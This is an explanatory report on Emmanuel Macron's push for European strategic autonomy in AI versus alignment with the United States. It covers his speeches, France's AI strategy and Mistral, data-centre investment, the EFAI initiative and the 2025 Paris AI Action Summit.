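# Macron and the French government on European strategic autonomy in AI versus alignment with the United States

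## What Macron has said about Europe and the United States, 2017 to 2024

European governments disagree about whether to build their own capacity in artificial intelligence (AI) or use America's. Emmanuel Macron, who became president of France in 2017, has argued for building European capacity since his first months in office.

Up to 2024, Macron seldom argued for European autonomy in AI alone. He made it part of a broader argument that Europe must be able to act without relying on either the United States or China, and most of what he said on that subject concerned defence, energy and trade. His governments applied this reasoning to AI through a national AI strategy and support for the Paris company Mistral, but the reasoning predates those policies.

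Macron wants Europe to have what he calls strategic autonomy, the ability to decide and act on vital matters without needing another power's permission or supplies. In technology, this is called technological sovereignty, which means controlling the suppliers of chips, computing, cloud services and AI models, or having a real choice among them. The rival policy, US alignment, means building on American AI technology and coordinating export controls and supply chains with Washington, chiefly against China. One example is Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain pact that the EU joined in 2026.

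Macron has denied that by "autonomy" he means neutrality or leaving the Western alliance, as critics tend to assume. In June 2023 he told CNN's Fareed Zakaria that he had never placed France at an equal distance from China and the United States, and that France was America's ally in NATO and shared its values, according to the transcript published by the French Embassy in Bangladesh, *President Macron’s interview after the Summit For A New Global Financial Impact* (2023). He does not mean self-sufficiency either. Two months earlier, in an interview that Worldcrunch published in English, he said he wanted Europe to stop depending on others while keeping its value chains integrated "wherever possible".

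### The Sorbonne speech of September 2017

Macron (2017) set out the idea of a sovereign Europe in *Initiative for Europe*, a speech at the Sorbonne university in Paris. He used "sovereignty" to mean the ability to exist in today's world and defend one's own values and interests, and he thought no European country could manage it alone. He listed six "keys" to it: security, borders, foreign policy, the ecological transition, digital technology, and industrial and monetary power. The list reflected his view that Europe had grown up sheltered, with the United States looking after its security, and that the United States was now gradually and inevitably withdrawing. He concluded that Europe needed to be able to run military operations by itself, though "in complement to NATO".

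One of Macron's two aims for digital technology was to create European companies able to compete. He argued that Europe had to produce its own leaders rather than complain that the existing ones were American and would soon be Chinese as well. He proposed that Europe create, within two years, an agency for breakthrough innovation modelled on DARPA, the American defence department's agency for high-risk research. It would fund work "in new areas such as artificial intelligence" and accept that some of it would fail. He said the agency would make Europe "an innovator and not a follower".

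Macron also said that the digital world had only one law, the survival of the fittest, and that it was up to Europe to write better rules on personal data, copyright and taxing platforms in the countries where they create value.

In the digital part of the speech, Macron mentioned AI only as an example of what the agency might fund. In 2017 he saw Europe's digital weakness as a shortage of inventions and large companies, and his argument did not yet include hardware such as chips and data centres.

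### The interview of April 2023

In April 2023 Macron made a three-day state visit to China, accompanied for part of it by the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. On 7 April he spoke to reporters from the French daily Les Echos, Politico and French public radio aboard the presidential plane. The interview came out on 9 April. Most outlets say it took place on the flight home, but Stars and Stripes (2023) says it was on the flight from Beijing to Guangzhou.

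The remark that caused the trouble was about Taiwan, not technology. Macron asked whether Europe had an interest in speeding up a crisis there and answered no. He said the worst thing would be for Europeans to become "followers on this topic" and take their cue from the American agenda and a Chinese overreaction. CNN (2023) reported that he had warned against being "just America's followers" when asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but in the Worldcrunch text those words appear in a later answer, which began with American industrial subsidies. So he did use "followers" more broadly, but not in the widely quoted remark.

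Macron mentioned AI once in the interview. He said Europe must not depend on others for critical things, and named energy, self-defence, social networks and artificial intelligence. Once Europeans no longer have a choice in these because they lack the infrastructure, he said, they "will be out of history for a moment". Unlike in 2017, he spoke of infrastructure and described the danger as a loss of choice.

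Translation has made some of Macron's words stronger. Worldcrunch has Europe becoming a "third superpower" and refers to the "U.S. agenda", where Chronicle.lu (2023) has "third pole" and "American rhythm". Becoming a pole is a much smaller ambition than becoming a superpower, and a complaint about rhythm is more about speed than direction.

Politico published the interview with a note saying that Macron's office had insisted on checking his quotations before publication, and that some passages in which he "spoke even more frankly about Taiwan and Europe's strategic autonomy" had been removed. Stars and Stripes and the Associated Press both relayed the note, but neither reported what the missing passages contained, and both relied on Politico's account. The Associated Press added that such checking is common in France. If the note is right, Macron's staff reviewed the published wording and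 were comfortable with it, so it was not a slip that went unnoticed.

### The reaction, and Macron's reply

The interview appeared while Chinese forces were rehearsing an encirclement of Taiwan, in drills that began the day after Macron left China. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and from 2025 secretary of state, posted a video asking whether Macron spoke for Europe. Rubio said that if Macron did, and Europe would not pick sides over Taiwan, "maybe then we should not be taking sides either" over Ukraine. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, called Macron's comments disgraceful. Donald Trump, then out of office, said that Macron was in China "kissing his ass", meaning President Xi Jinping's, as DW reported in *Macron says being an ally 'doesn't mean being a vassal'* (2023). The Biden White House played down the comments.

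Taiwan's foreign ministry also responded mildly. You Si-kun, the speaker of Taiwan's parliament, was harsher and asked whether liberty, equality and fraternity had gone out of fashion, according to the BBC's *Macron on Taiwan*. The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), a network of legislators critical of Beijing, told Macron, "you do not speak for Europe". Two French senators, André Gattolin and Olivier Cadic, signed that statement. Beijing was pleased, but its approval did not help Macron with anyone else.

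The fullest objection came from Mateusz Morawiecki, Poland's prime minister until December 2023, who proposed a strategic partnership with the United States in place of strategic autonomy from it. At an Atlantic Council event in Washington on 13 April, he described this partnership as including American tanks and fighter jets, American help with nuclear energy, and work with American companies on cloud computing and AI. In remarks that the Washington Examiner quoted in *Poland’s prime minister*, he said autonomy "sounds fancy" but meant moving Europe's centre of gravity towards China and cutting its ties with America.

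That account of the interview is unfair, because Macron said in it that strategic autonomy means having views that converge with Washington's while Europe has its own strategy on Ukraine, China and sanctions. Morawiecki's criticism of the impression it left was better founded. *France's Macron is sending China the wrong signals*, a commentary from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, similarly argued that Macron seemed to equate the United States and China and to overlook France's alliance with the United States. Three years later the two men seem closer. In April 2026 Morawiecki called for an "economic NATO" joining the EU and the United States, and he added, in a point Macron could have endorsed, that Europeans who want to be America's equal partners must first become strong themselves, according to Brussels Signal's *Former Polish PM Morawiecki calls for ‘economic NATO’* (2026).

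Macron answered his critics in Amsterdam on 12 April 2023. "Being an ally doesn't mean being a vassal," he said, in BNN Bloomberg's (2023) version. By "vassal" he meant a Europe so dependent on another power that it must follow that power's decisions. He said allies act together on what they have jointly decided but keep the right to think for themselves, and that France still supported the status quo on Taiwan. The reply counters the charge of disloyalty but does not address the complaint that his timing was terrible.

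### The Sorbonne speech of April 2024

A year later, back at the Sorbonne, Macron (2024) warned in *Speech on Europe* that Europe was "mortal" and could die, depending on choices it had to make now. He wanted it to lead the world by 2030 in five sectors: artificial intelligence, quantum computing, space, biotechnology, and new forms of energy such as hydrogen, small modular reactors and fusion.

Macron said, without naming a source, that Europe had 3% of the world's computing capacity. He said it needed at least 20% by 2030 to 2035 to be a credible player in AI, which means multiplying its share by almost seven. The world total is also growing. If it grew tenfold over the period, Europe's own capacity would have to grow about 67 times.

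He then asked for the EU treaties to include a European preference in defence and space, meaning that public buyers would favour European suppliers. For AI and green technology, he instead asked for an exemption from free competition, so that governments could support companies on a scale EU law normally forbids. He argued that China and the United States already over-subsidised theirs. He called for common European investment rather than separate national subsidies, which would break up the single market. He estimated that defence, AI and the green transition together needed an extra €650 billion to €1 trillion a year.

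A second translated speech, Macron's *Europe—It Can Die. A New Paradigm at The Sorbonne* (2024), explains his urgency. He said that the location of AI and computing capacity would be settled in the next five or ten years, and more probably in five. His tone on regulation had also changed. In 2017 he had wanted Europe to write the rules of the digital world. In 2024 he still took credit for the rules it had written since, but said that Europe regulated too much and invested too little. He still wanted a European pillar inside NATO and a Europe that was "never the vassal of the United States".

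Gérard Araud, French ambassador in Washington from 2014 to 2019, reviewed the speech in the Atlantic Council's *‘Our Europe is mortal. It can die.’ Decoding Macron’s Sorbonne speech*. He agreed with the diagnosis but called the programme "a very French agenda" with protectionist undertones, and expected northern European countries to contest and limit it. He saw Macron as a Cassandra and thought he had raised expectations he would never meet.

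### How well the argument holds

The 2023 interview contains the reasoning on which the rest depends. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. A Europe that depends on another power for something vital loses its choice in the matter.
2. Washington puts American interests first and China second, and everything else, Europe included, comes after.
3. If the United States and China clash before Europe has built its own capacity, Europe will have neither the time nor the money to build it, and will become a vassal.
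4. So Europe should build first, and should not adopt a timetable that others have set.

Europe's experience with Russian gas only partly supports the claim that dependence removes choice. Europe had relied far too much on one seller, as Macron said himself, but it moved away from that seller faster than almost anyone expected, partly by buying from the United States and Qatar. Macron defended those purchases as diversification. His argument implies that relying on a single source removes choice and that having several foreign sources can restore much of it. A European company that wants an AI model can already choose among several American firms, but all of them answer to one government. Macron told Zakaria that a country dependent on another is in trouble the day the other's leadership decides "to completely flip flop", and that he had lived through this once, with Trump. Dependence in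 AI was tested in June 2026, when Washington cut foreigners off from two leading American models.

Later American statements supported Macron's claim that Europe ranked third among American priorities, a ranking he called legitimate. A Polish government document quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, telling Europeans in February 2025 that "stark strategic realities" kept the United States from focusing primarily on their security. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance saying it was in neither side's interest for Europe to be America's "permanent security vassal", a word Macron had already used. Ranking third did not mean Europe had been abandoned, however, and in 2023 and 2024 American arms and money were helping to keep Ukraine in the war.

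People who agree with Macron that American attention is scarce can draw the opposite conclusion from his, that Europe should be careful to keep it. Joseph de Weck, who wrote a book on Macron, told Stars and Stripes that every European politician's priority should have been to keep the United States engaged in Ukraine. American officials told CNN that Macron's words made the alliance harder to defend to lawmakers in Washington. The disagreement depends on whether European tact can help sustain American commitment or whether that commitment will decline regardless. Hegseth's speech, nearly two years after the interview, is some evidence that it will decline regardless, though it doesn't show what a more tactful Europe would have achieved.

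The effect on Europe of a clash between the two powers is harder to judge, because the nearest precedent, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, had mixed effects. Europe needed weapons quickly and bought what was available. Macron noted in 2024 that three quarters of the European Peace Facility, the EU fund that paid for much of the military aid, went on equipment from outside Europe. He had feared that an emergency would deepen dependence in this way. Yet in the same speech he credited the pandemic with leading to €800 billion of common European borrowing, and the war with leading to a European plan to end dependence in semiconductors and raw materials. These cases suggest that a crisis produces money and political will, but that the orders go to whichever suppliers have stock. That is little comfort for AI, where the stock is American-designed chips, most of them made in Taiwan.

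Taiwan is also where the premise is weakest. Macron described a conflict there as one of the "crises that aren't Europe's". IPAC objected that he was disregarding the island's vital place in the world economy. That objection is hard to answer for anyone who wants Europe to own more computing capacity, because a war that stopped the chip factories would also stop Europe's building programme. This is arguably a reason to want calm, as Macron did, but de Weck pointed out that saying so in public lets Xi count on a soft European response, which lowers deterrence. Macron's remarks may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of the several calm years the plan needs.

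The value of the remaining advice, to build first, depends on how much Europe actually builds. In the interview Macron said that nearly everything in the 2017 speech had been done and that the battle of ideas was won. A year later, Araud wrote that hardly any of its proposals had been carried out. They were counting different things, since Macron had in mind common debt and new European laws on chips, raw materials and clean industry, which are real. But the 2017 proposal that bore most directly on AI was the innovation agency, due within two years, and in April 2024 Macron himself described Europe's DARPA as "not yet fully fledged".

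## How France has tried to build AI of its own

France's AI programme began in March 2018, six months after the first Sorbonne speech, when Macron announced a national strategy based on a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. The state has spent modestly on it since. Most of the large sums ministers quote are promises by private investors, many of them foreign, so it is hard to call the result autonomous.

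### The national strategy

The fullest account of the public funding is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an audit by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. For the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, the government planned to spend about €1.5 billion and committed less than €1.3 billion. These figures are approximate because officials had great trouble reconstructing them for the auditors.

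| Area, 2018–2022 | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research got more money than planned, while the budget for bringing AI into the economy shrank by 70%. The second phase, which the government announced in November 2021, was supposed to correct this. ChatGPT came out a year later, and the government had to move money into generative AI, which it had not anticipated. It budgeted €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first promised, and had spent 35% of that reduced budget by June 2025.

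The auditors still credit the strategy with results. At the start of 2023 France had one company working on generative models, and within months it had about ten. The number of French AI start-ups has doubled since 2021, to more than 1,000. The auditors also cite France's rise from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. The rise is weaker evidence, because a different index, which the French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) prefers, already ranked France third in 2023.

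The failures were mostly outside research. The auditors found that businesses, schools and the civil service had received little help in adopting AI, and that work on about a third of Villani's recommendations had barely begun. Adoption matters for autonomy because European suppliers need European customers. Macron has made the same point, and in July 2025 his government set a target that every large company, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of very small ones would use AI by 2030.

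A third phase began in February 2025, and in June 2026 the government announced another €655 million through France 2030, its general investment plan. Atlantico, in *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard* (2026), called the sum derisory beside American spending. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a written question to the minister for AI, the opposition deputy Antoine Valentin cited a Stanford University estimate that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. €655 million is about one day's investment at that rate, though the comparison is a little unfair because subsidies and private investment serve different purposes. Valentin made a better criticism of the government's management when he noted that the post of national AI coordinator was empty for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026.

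### Mistral

Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch from Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta, founded the AI company Mistral in Paris in April 2023. It has become the centre of France's effort to build its own AI. According to Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), Macron pressed France's biggest companies to work with Mistral, and Mensch, its chief executive, often visits the Élysée, the presidential palace. In November 2025 the French and German governments said they would set up a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public services.

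France gave its AI companies its most contentious help during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, as the talks were nearing their end, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. The three governments proposed codes of conduct instead, which would at first carry no penalties. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France also feared that early rules would hold back the few European developers, while the American leaders could afford to comply. Critics noted that Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, was by then a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral.

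France lost the main point. The Act places binding duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. It requires less paperwork for most open-weights models, whose developers release the parameters so that anyone can run the models on their own machines. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral launched its best model without open weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament understandably felt misled, since they had heard so much about protecting an independent European champion.

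Mistral released its first model with open weights in September 2023, and it still did so with Large 3 in December 2025 and Large 4 in October 2026. Releasing weights may be the most useful thing it does for autonomy. A customer who has downloaded them can keep using them whatever Mistral or any government later decides, but a company that rents a model over the internet can lose access overnight, as foreign users of two American models did in June 2026.

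Mistral makes the best models in Europe, but American companies make the strongest models overall and Chinese companies make the best open-weights ones. Macron conceded in November 2025 that the United States and China were at the forefront of large language models. The figures in Valentin's question, 40 notable American models in 2024 and three French ones, give a rough measure of the gap in output.

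Mistral's funding is more European than its critics acknowledge. Valentin wrote that its main investors are non-European, and American funds did back it early. But Kaufmann (2026) reports in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, took an 11% stake in 2025. That September, Mistral announced that it had raised about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion.

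In 2026 Mistral signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft, which O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *La Machine #86*, called a striking twist in the debate on sovereignty. Mistral will supply Microsoft with computing capacity in Europe, running on thousands of Nvidia chips, and Microsoft will promote Mistral's models in its own products. The American company is the customer, which is better for Europe than the usual arrangement. But some of the capacity Mistral builds will serve an American cloud company, even though Mensch wrote in Mistral AI's policy playbook for Europe that "controlling our AI and infrastructure is not optional".

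### The data centres

At the Paris summit of February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI infrastructure and presented it as an answer to Stargate, the American data-centre project that Donald Trump had promoted a few weeks earlier. The money was to come from investors, not the French budget. The United Arab Emirates made the largest pledge, of €30 to €50 billion, and the Canadian investor Brookfield promised another €20 billion. Together the two pledges made up roughly half to two thirds of the total.

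Macron personally negotiated the Emirati pledge with President Mohamed bin Zayed. It pays for a campus near Paris that the Emirati fund MGX is developing with Mistral, Nvidia and the French public investment bank. By June 2026 the partners had doubled its planned capacity to 3 gigawatts (GW), about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. The Japanese group SoftBank then promised up to €75 billion for French projects, including three sites in northern France. Stanciuc described the French offer as "built on other people's billions" in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026).

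Investors come to France for its plentiful nuclear power, which is low in carbon and cheaper than electricity in Britain. OpenAI paused a data-centre project in Britain in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. But France's supply is limited. Bloomberg reported that SoftBank's three sites alone would need nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant. In 2022 Macron promised up to 14 new reactors, but reactors take far longer to build than data centres, so for years the new sites will compete with homes and factories for existing power. Local opposition has also begun, over water, housing and the small number of permanent jobs.

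Some pledges have also fallen through. In 2025 Fluidstack, a cloud-computing start-up, promised €10 billion for a supercomputing site, equal to 9% of the €109 billion, but then abandoned the project. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries never went ahead with a planned investment in France, despite the offer of large subsidies. Nobody yet knows whether SoftBank can finance everything it has promised around the world. The Emirati campus has grown since 2025, so the plan is more than an announcement, but the headline totals are best read as upper limits.

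### European preference

In April 2024 Macron asked for a European preference only in defence and space, but by November 2025 he wanted one in public purchasing generally. He told the Adopt AI Summit in Paris that China buys only Chinese products and America favours American ones, while Europe has "a non-European preference de facto", as Science|Business reported in *Europe must be less naïve and support homegrown technologies*. He also wanted the EU to apply sovereignty criteria when it chooses sites for its AI "gigafactories", planned data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. A group of French companies, including Orange, Capgemini and the state-owned electricity company EDF, has since launched a bid to build one in France.

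His request to private companies was milder. "When there is an existing, competitive European solution, please adopt it," he said. Because he specified "competitive", a company that thinks the American product is better can buy it without going against his request. A legal preference would bind public buyers even when the European product was somewhat worse or more expensive. Taxpayers would bear that cost at first, in the hope that guaranteed orders would help European suppliers catch up. The economist Philippe Aghion, who co-chaired Macron's AI commission, put more emphasis on competition policy and open-source software at the same summit. He too feared that American giants would dominate AI as they had the cloud.

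Other EU governments have resisted French ideas of this kind before. A 2026 report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, describes a long dispute over an EU security certificate for cloud services. France, with Italy and Spain, wanted a top level that would protect data from foreign laws. Most other governments, including the German and Dutch ones, wanted something more flexible. In January 2026 the European Commission confined the certificate to cybersecurity and left the question of European infrastructure to a later law.

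Some buyers are choosing European suppliers without a law requiring it. Airbus has chosen the French cloud provider Scaleway for sensitive industrial and defence work, and plans to transfer about 70 critical applications by the end of 2028 and perhaps 900 within five or six years. The French state's record is mixed. Its intelligence service uses software from Palantir, the American data-analysis company. France and Germany have agreed to explore a European alternative to Palantir's military software, with a French system called Arcadia as one possible basis, but they are still far from replacing a working system. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a deputy quoted the state auditors' conclusion that France was struggling to meet its ambition for digital sovereignty.

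### EFAI and the industrial alliance

Macron's latest attempt is more European than French. On 2 December 2026, he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, co-chaired a Tech Creators Summit at the Élysée with eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Mistral and ASML plan to build computing capacity for advanced models, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan large chip design centres. About 80 companies also presented some 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, according to *Intelligence artificielle : Macron réunit huit géants européens* (Yehaiten, 2026).

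The Élysée estimated that the industrial projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's output by 2030 to 2035. That is a little under 1% of the EU's economy, which is a lot to expect from projects that are still plans.

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at the same summit. EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory that publishes its science openly and looks beyond today's large language models. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) argues that some research is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing for universities. EFAI starts with more than €1 billion, of which private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Those partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip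 designer.

The participating countries also plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running without pause.

Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 chips in 2025, and xAI's newer site is larger. EFAI would have less than 6% as many chips as Colossus had a year earlier, and about a ninth of what the EU plans for a single gigafactory. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, EFAI's share would draw about 23 megawatts, less than 1% of the Emirati campus's planned capacity.

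That is too little computing power to compete with the American leaders on scale, but it is still a serious amount for research. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, its leading model in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using under 3 million for its V3 model later that year. EFAI could run many experiments of DeepSeek's size, provided the public machines are modern enough. It is betting that a new method will matter more than scale. That is plausible for a research laboratory but risky as a plan for technological sovereignty, because if the method works, companies with 20 times the chips can copy it from the published papers.

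### Which parts Europe controls

The French answer to complaints about foreign money and chips is that autonomy requires control or a real choice, not self-sufficiency. Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that a sovereign country also needs substantial abilities of its own in key technologies. This standard is reasonable, and France does not meet all of it.

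Energy passes. France imports its uranium, but it can buy from several countries and store years of supply, and it owns the reactors.

A foreign company can refuse to build a data centre in France, as Fluidstack did, but once the centre is built, the company cannot move the building abroad and the site stays under French law. This gives France some control, although the owner decides who rents the chips. France would have more control if it made access for European users a condition of its help with land and power.

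Customers who care enough to switch to a European cloud provider can do so, and Airbus shows that such a provider can win demanding work. Most customers have not moved, and three American companies hold about 70% of the European market, according to Valentin. Microsoft and Amazon have announced more than €5.2 billion of investment in France, over twice what the French state put into the first two phases of its AI strategy. The French defence company Thales runs a hybrid service, S3NS, on Google's technology, and it has France's strictest security label. Hybrids like this protect data from American courts better than an ordinary American cloud does, but they still need Google's updates.

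Mistral's open-weight models are a real alternative to American ones for everyday work, but the strongest models are all American. How much this gap matters depends on the task. Mistral is good enough for a town hall summarising letters, but it may not be for a team defending a power grid against attackers who have better models.

Europe lacks autonomy in chips. Its two suppliers, Nvidia and AMD, are both subject to US government control, so AMD's place in EFAI gives buyers more choice without reducing Europe's dependence on the United States. ASML gives Europe some bargaining power because the makers of advanced chips need its machines, but it does not supply the chips themselves. The Cour des comptes recommended "a realistic ambition" on components, in effect advising the government not to promise a French Nvidia.

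The failure on chips undermines everything built on them, though more slowly than critics suggest, because installed chips would keep working after an export ban. Such a ban would stop Europe from adding computing capacity and leave it with ageing machines after a few years, whereas a ban on an American model would take effect the same day. French policy has so far reduced the risk of suddenly losing access to models, mainly through Mistral, but has done little about the slower risk from chips.

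### The succession in 2027

Macron cannot stand again in 2027, and Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that he had no clear successor. The economist Sylvain Bersinger told Bloomberg that many of the likely candidates would claim to reject Macron's legacy. They may have less of his AI policy to undo than they suggest, because most of the contracts are private and EFAI's funding runs for five years.

Two of Macron's former prime ministers, Édouard Philippe and Gabriel Attal, hope to win over his voters. Philippe led the government when the 2018 strategy began, so he would find it hard to disown. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon has called for the "decolonization of technology" from American influence. He shares Macron's concern about dependence on American technology but proposes a stronger response. A president who took his phrase literally would object to the American chips and cloud services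 that the new data centres are likely to use.

Polls in June showed that the far-right National Rally was likely to reach the final round with either Marine Le Pen or Jordan Bardella as its candidate. The party has backed faster permits for data centres and courted business leaders. Bersinger doubts that its position is settled, because it is "one day being pro tech" and protectionist the next. Its allies in the Union des droites pour la République, Valentin's party, attack Macron for delivering too little sovereignty. Valentin asked the government where it would host the "sovereign" AI assistant it had promised civil servants by the end of 2026, and whether it would still call the assistant sovereign if it ran on servers that were not.

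## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025, Macron hosted the third in a series of international AI summits at the Grand Palais in Paris. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most capable models, and South Korea held the second in May 2024. Macron called his the AI Action Summit, and by "action" he mostly meant investing in AI and using it.

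### From safety to action

Five days before the opening, Macron's envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, told French deputies that France wanted to make AI concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She said it also had an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance.

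France also widened the guest list, bringing in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its meeting at 100 people from about 30. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *France's AI Action Summit* that the larger gathering made agreement much harder but suited France's aim of attracting investors.

Macron addressed those investors on the first evening, in a speech published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Donald Trump's energy slogan was "drill, baby, drill", but Macron said France had no need to drill: "it's just 'plug, baby, plug'". He pointed out that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before and had 35 sites ready for data centres. France does have surplus electricity, but data centres on the scale investors now plan would use a large share of it. Each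 gigawatt of data-centre capacity, running at full power, uses almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, about a tenth of what France exported.

Macron also promised a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy" for permits, named after the cathedral that France had reopened in December 2024, five years after the fire. The plan was to set a deadline, put one person in charge and simplify the procedures. But almost everyone in France wanted the cathedral restored, and data centres near towns don't have such broad support.

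### A third option, with India and China in the room

Bouverot told the deputies that France wanted a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese approaches, built on smaller open-source models designed for specific uses. Such models need less computing power and less energy, which Europe is short of. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself at the same hearing, said the two existing offers were a centralised, energy-intensive American one and a Chinese one that spread apparently more accessible tools.

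The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model that anyone could download, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 17%. Bouverot took this as proof that open source lets newcomers enter the field. The example was awkward for France because China, one of the two powers, was already offering much of what France had in mind. Bouverot argued that DeepSeek could give slanted replies on political questions, so a European model would differ in its values. That difference may matter to a ministry or a school, but probably less to a factory.

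Macron's version of the third option was more commercial. He urged European companies to buy European, a request he repeated that November, but assured his foreign guests that he had nothing against American or Asian products. In the same speech he promised new partnerships with American and Asian chipmakers. The next day he told the leaders, "We do not want any subjugation", and called for the whole planet to have open access to AI, as The Express Tribune reported in *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025).

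India helped make that last appeal credible. Macron said he had asked Prime Minister Narendra Modi to co-chair because both believed in AI that serves humanity and wanted to work with everyone "whatever the geopolitics will be". Modi was concerned that the technology should not leave the global South behind, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Without a partner of India's size, the third option would have looked like European industrial policy presented as diplomacy. The partnership continued when India hosted the next summit in 2026, where Macron again spoke about digital sovereignty and Franco-Indian cooperation.

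China's signature on the final declaration surprised some observers. The United States and China had both signed at Bletchley, but the United States did not sign in Paris. If China had also refused, the declaration would have lacked both leading AI countries, and France could hardly have presented it as a global agreement. China gave up very little by signing, however, because the declaration was not binding.

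### The declaration and Current AI

The full text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) sets six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. It contains few concrete measures. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of similar bodies to study AI's effects on jobs. They reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new ones.

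Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. A later count by the website Climate Action has 61 countries and the same two bodies. Both totals are far above the 29 signatories at Bletchley and the 11 at Seoul, though the Paris statement was easier to sign because it was so vague.

The most tangible result was Current AI, a non-profit fund for AI in the public interest. It began with pledges of €400 million towards a goal of €2.5 billion over five years, according to RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025). The money is for good-quality data and open-source tools, which are expensive to produce and which no single start-up has much reason to pay for. Free access to these makes developers less dependent on any one supplier, so Current AI supports autonomy in the sense of having a choice.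 It does not favour Europe in particular, because American and Chinese companies can use the same tools.

### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice president, gave his first foreign address in office on the second morning. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. His argument covered both rules and allies (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

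Vance said that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. His argument is strongest for small companies. A large firm can pay lawyers to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but a small one may find it easier to block European users, and Vance said that some had. Strict rules can therefore protect the large companies they are meant to restrain. Vance advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, and to ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

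Vance offered allies American technology. The United States had every layer of it, from chip design to applications, and he expected more than half of the world's AI spending in 2028 to take place there. On this view, a country could get the best tools now by building on American AI, or wait years for weaker ones of its own. Without naming China, he warned that partnering with authoritarian states, which had exported cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

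Much of the first part was familiar to the French, who had argued during the AI Act negotiations of 2023 that early rules would hurt small developers most. The second part had conditions attached. Vance said his government would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in the United States, with American chips. He also said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. An ally that accepted the offer on those terms would use the best models without hosting their development and would have to be careful about regulating their suppliers, which is quite close to what Macron means by a vassal.

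### Why Washington and London refused to sign

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. The United States reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateral governance and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain, by contrast, complained that the text did too little. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. France could perhaps have met the British objection with a tougher section on security, but satisfying Washington would have meant removing much of what India and the poorer countries had come for.

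### The safety critics and the French reply

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI were unhappy with the whole summit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement to Euronews (2025). He wanted the next one to focus on the risks of AI, the economic upheaval it would bring and "the need for democracies to keep the lead". He said on a podcast that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, "some people are going to look like fools" (transcribed in Reece, 2025).

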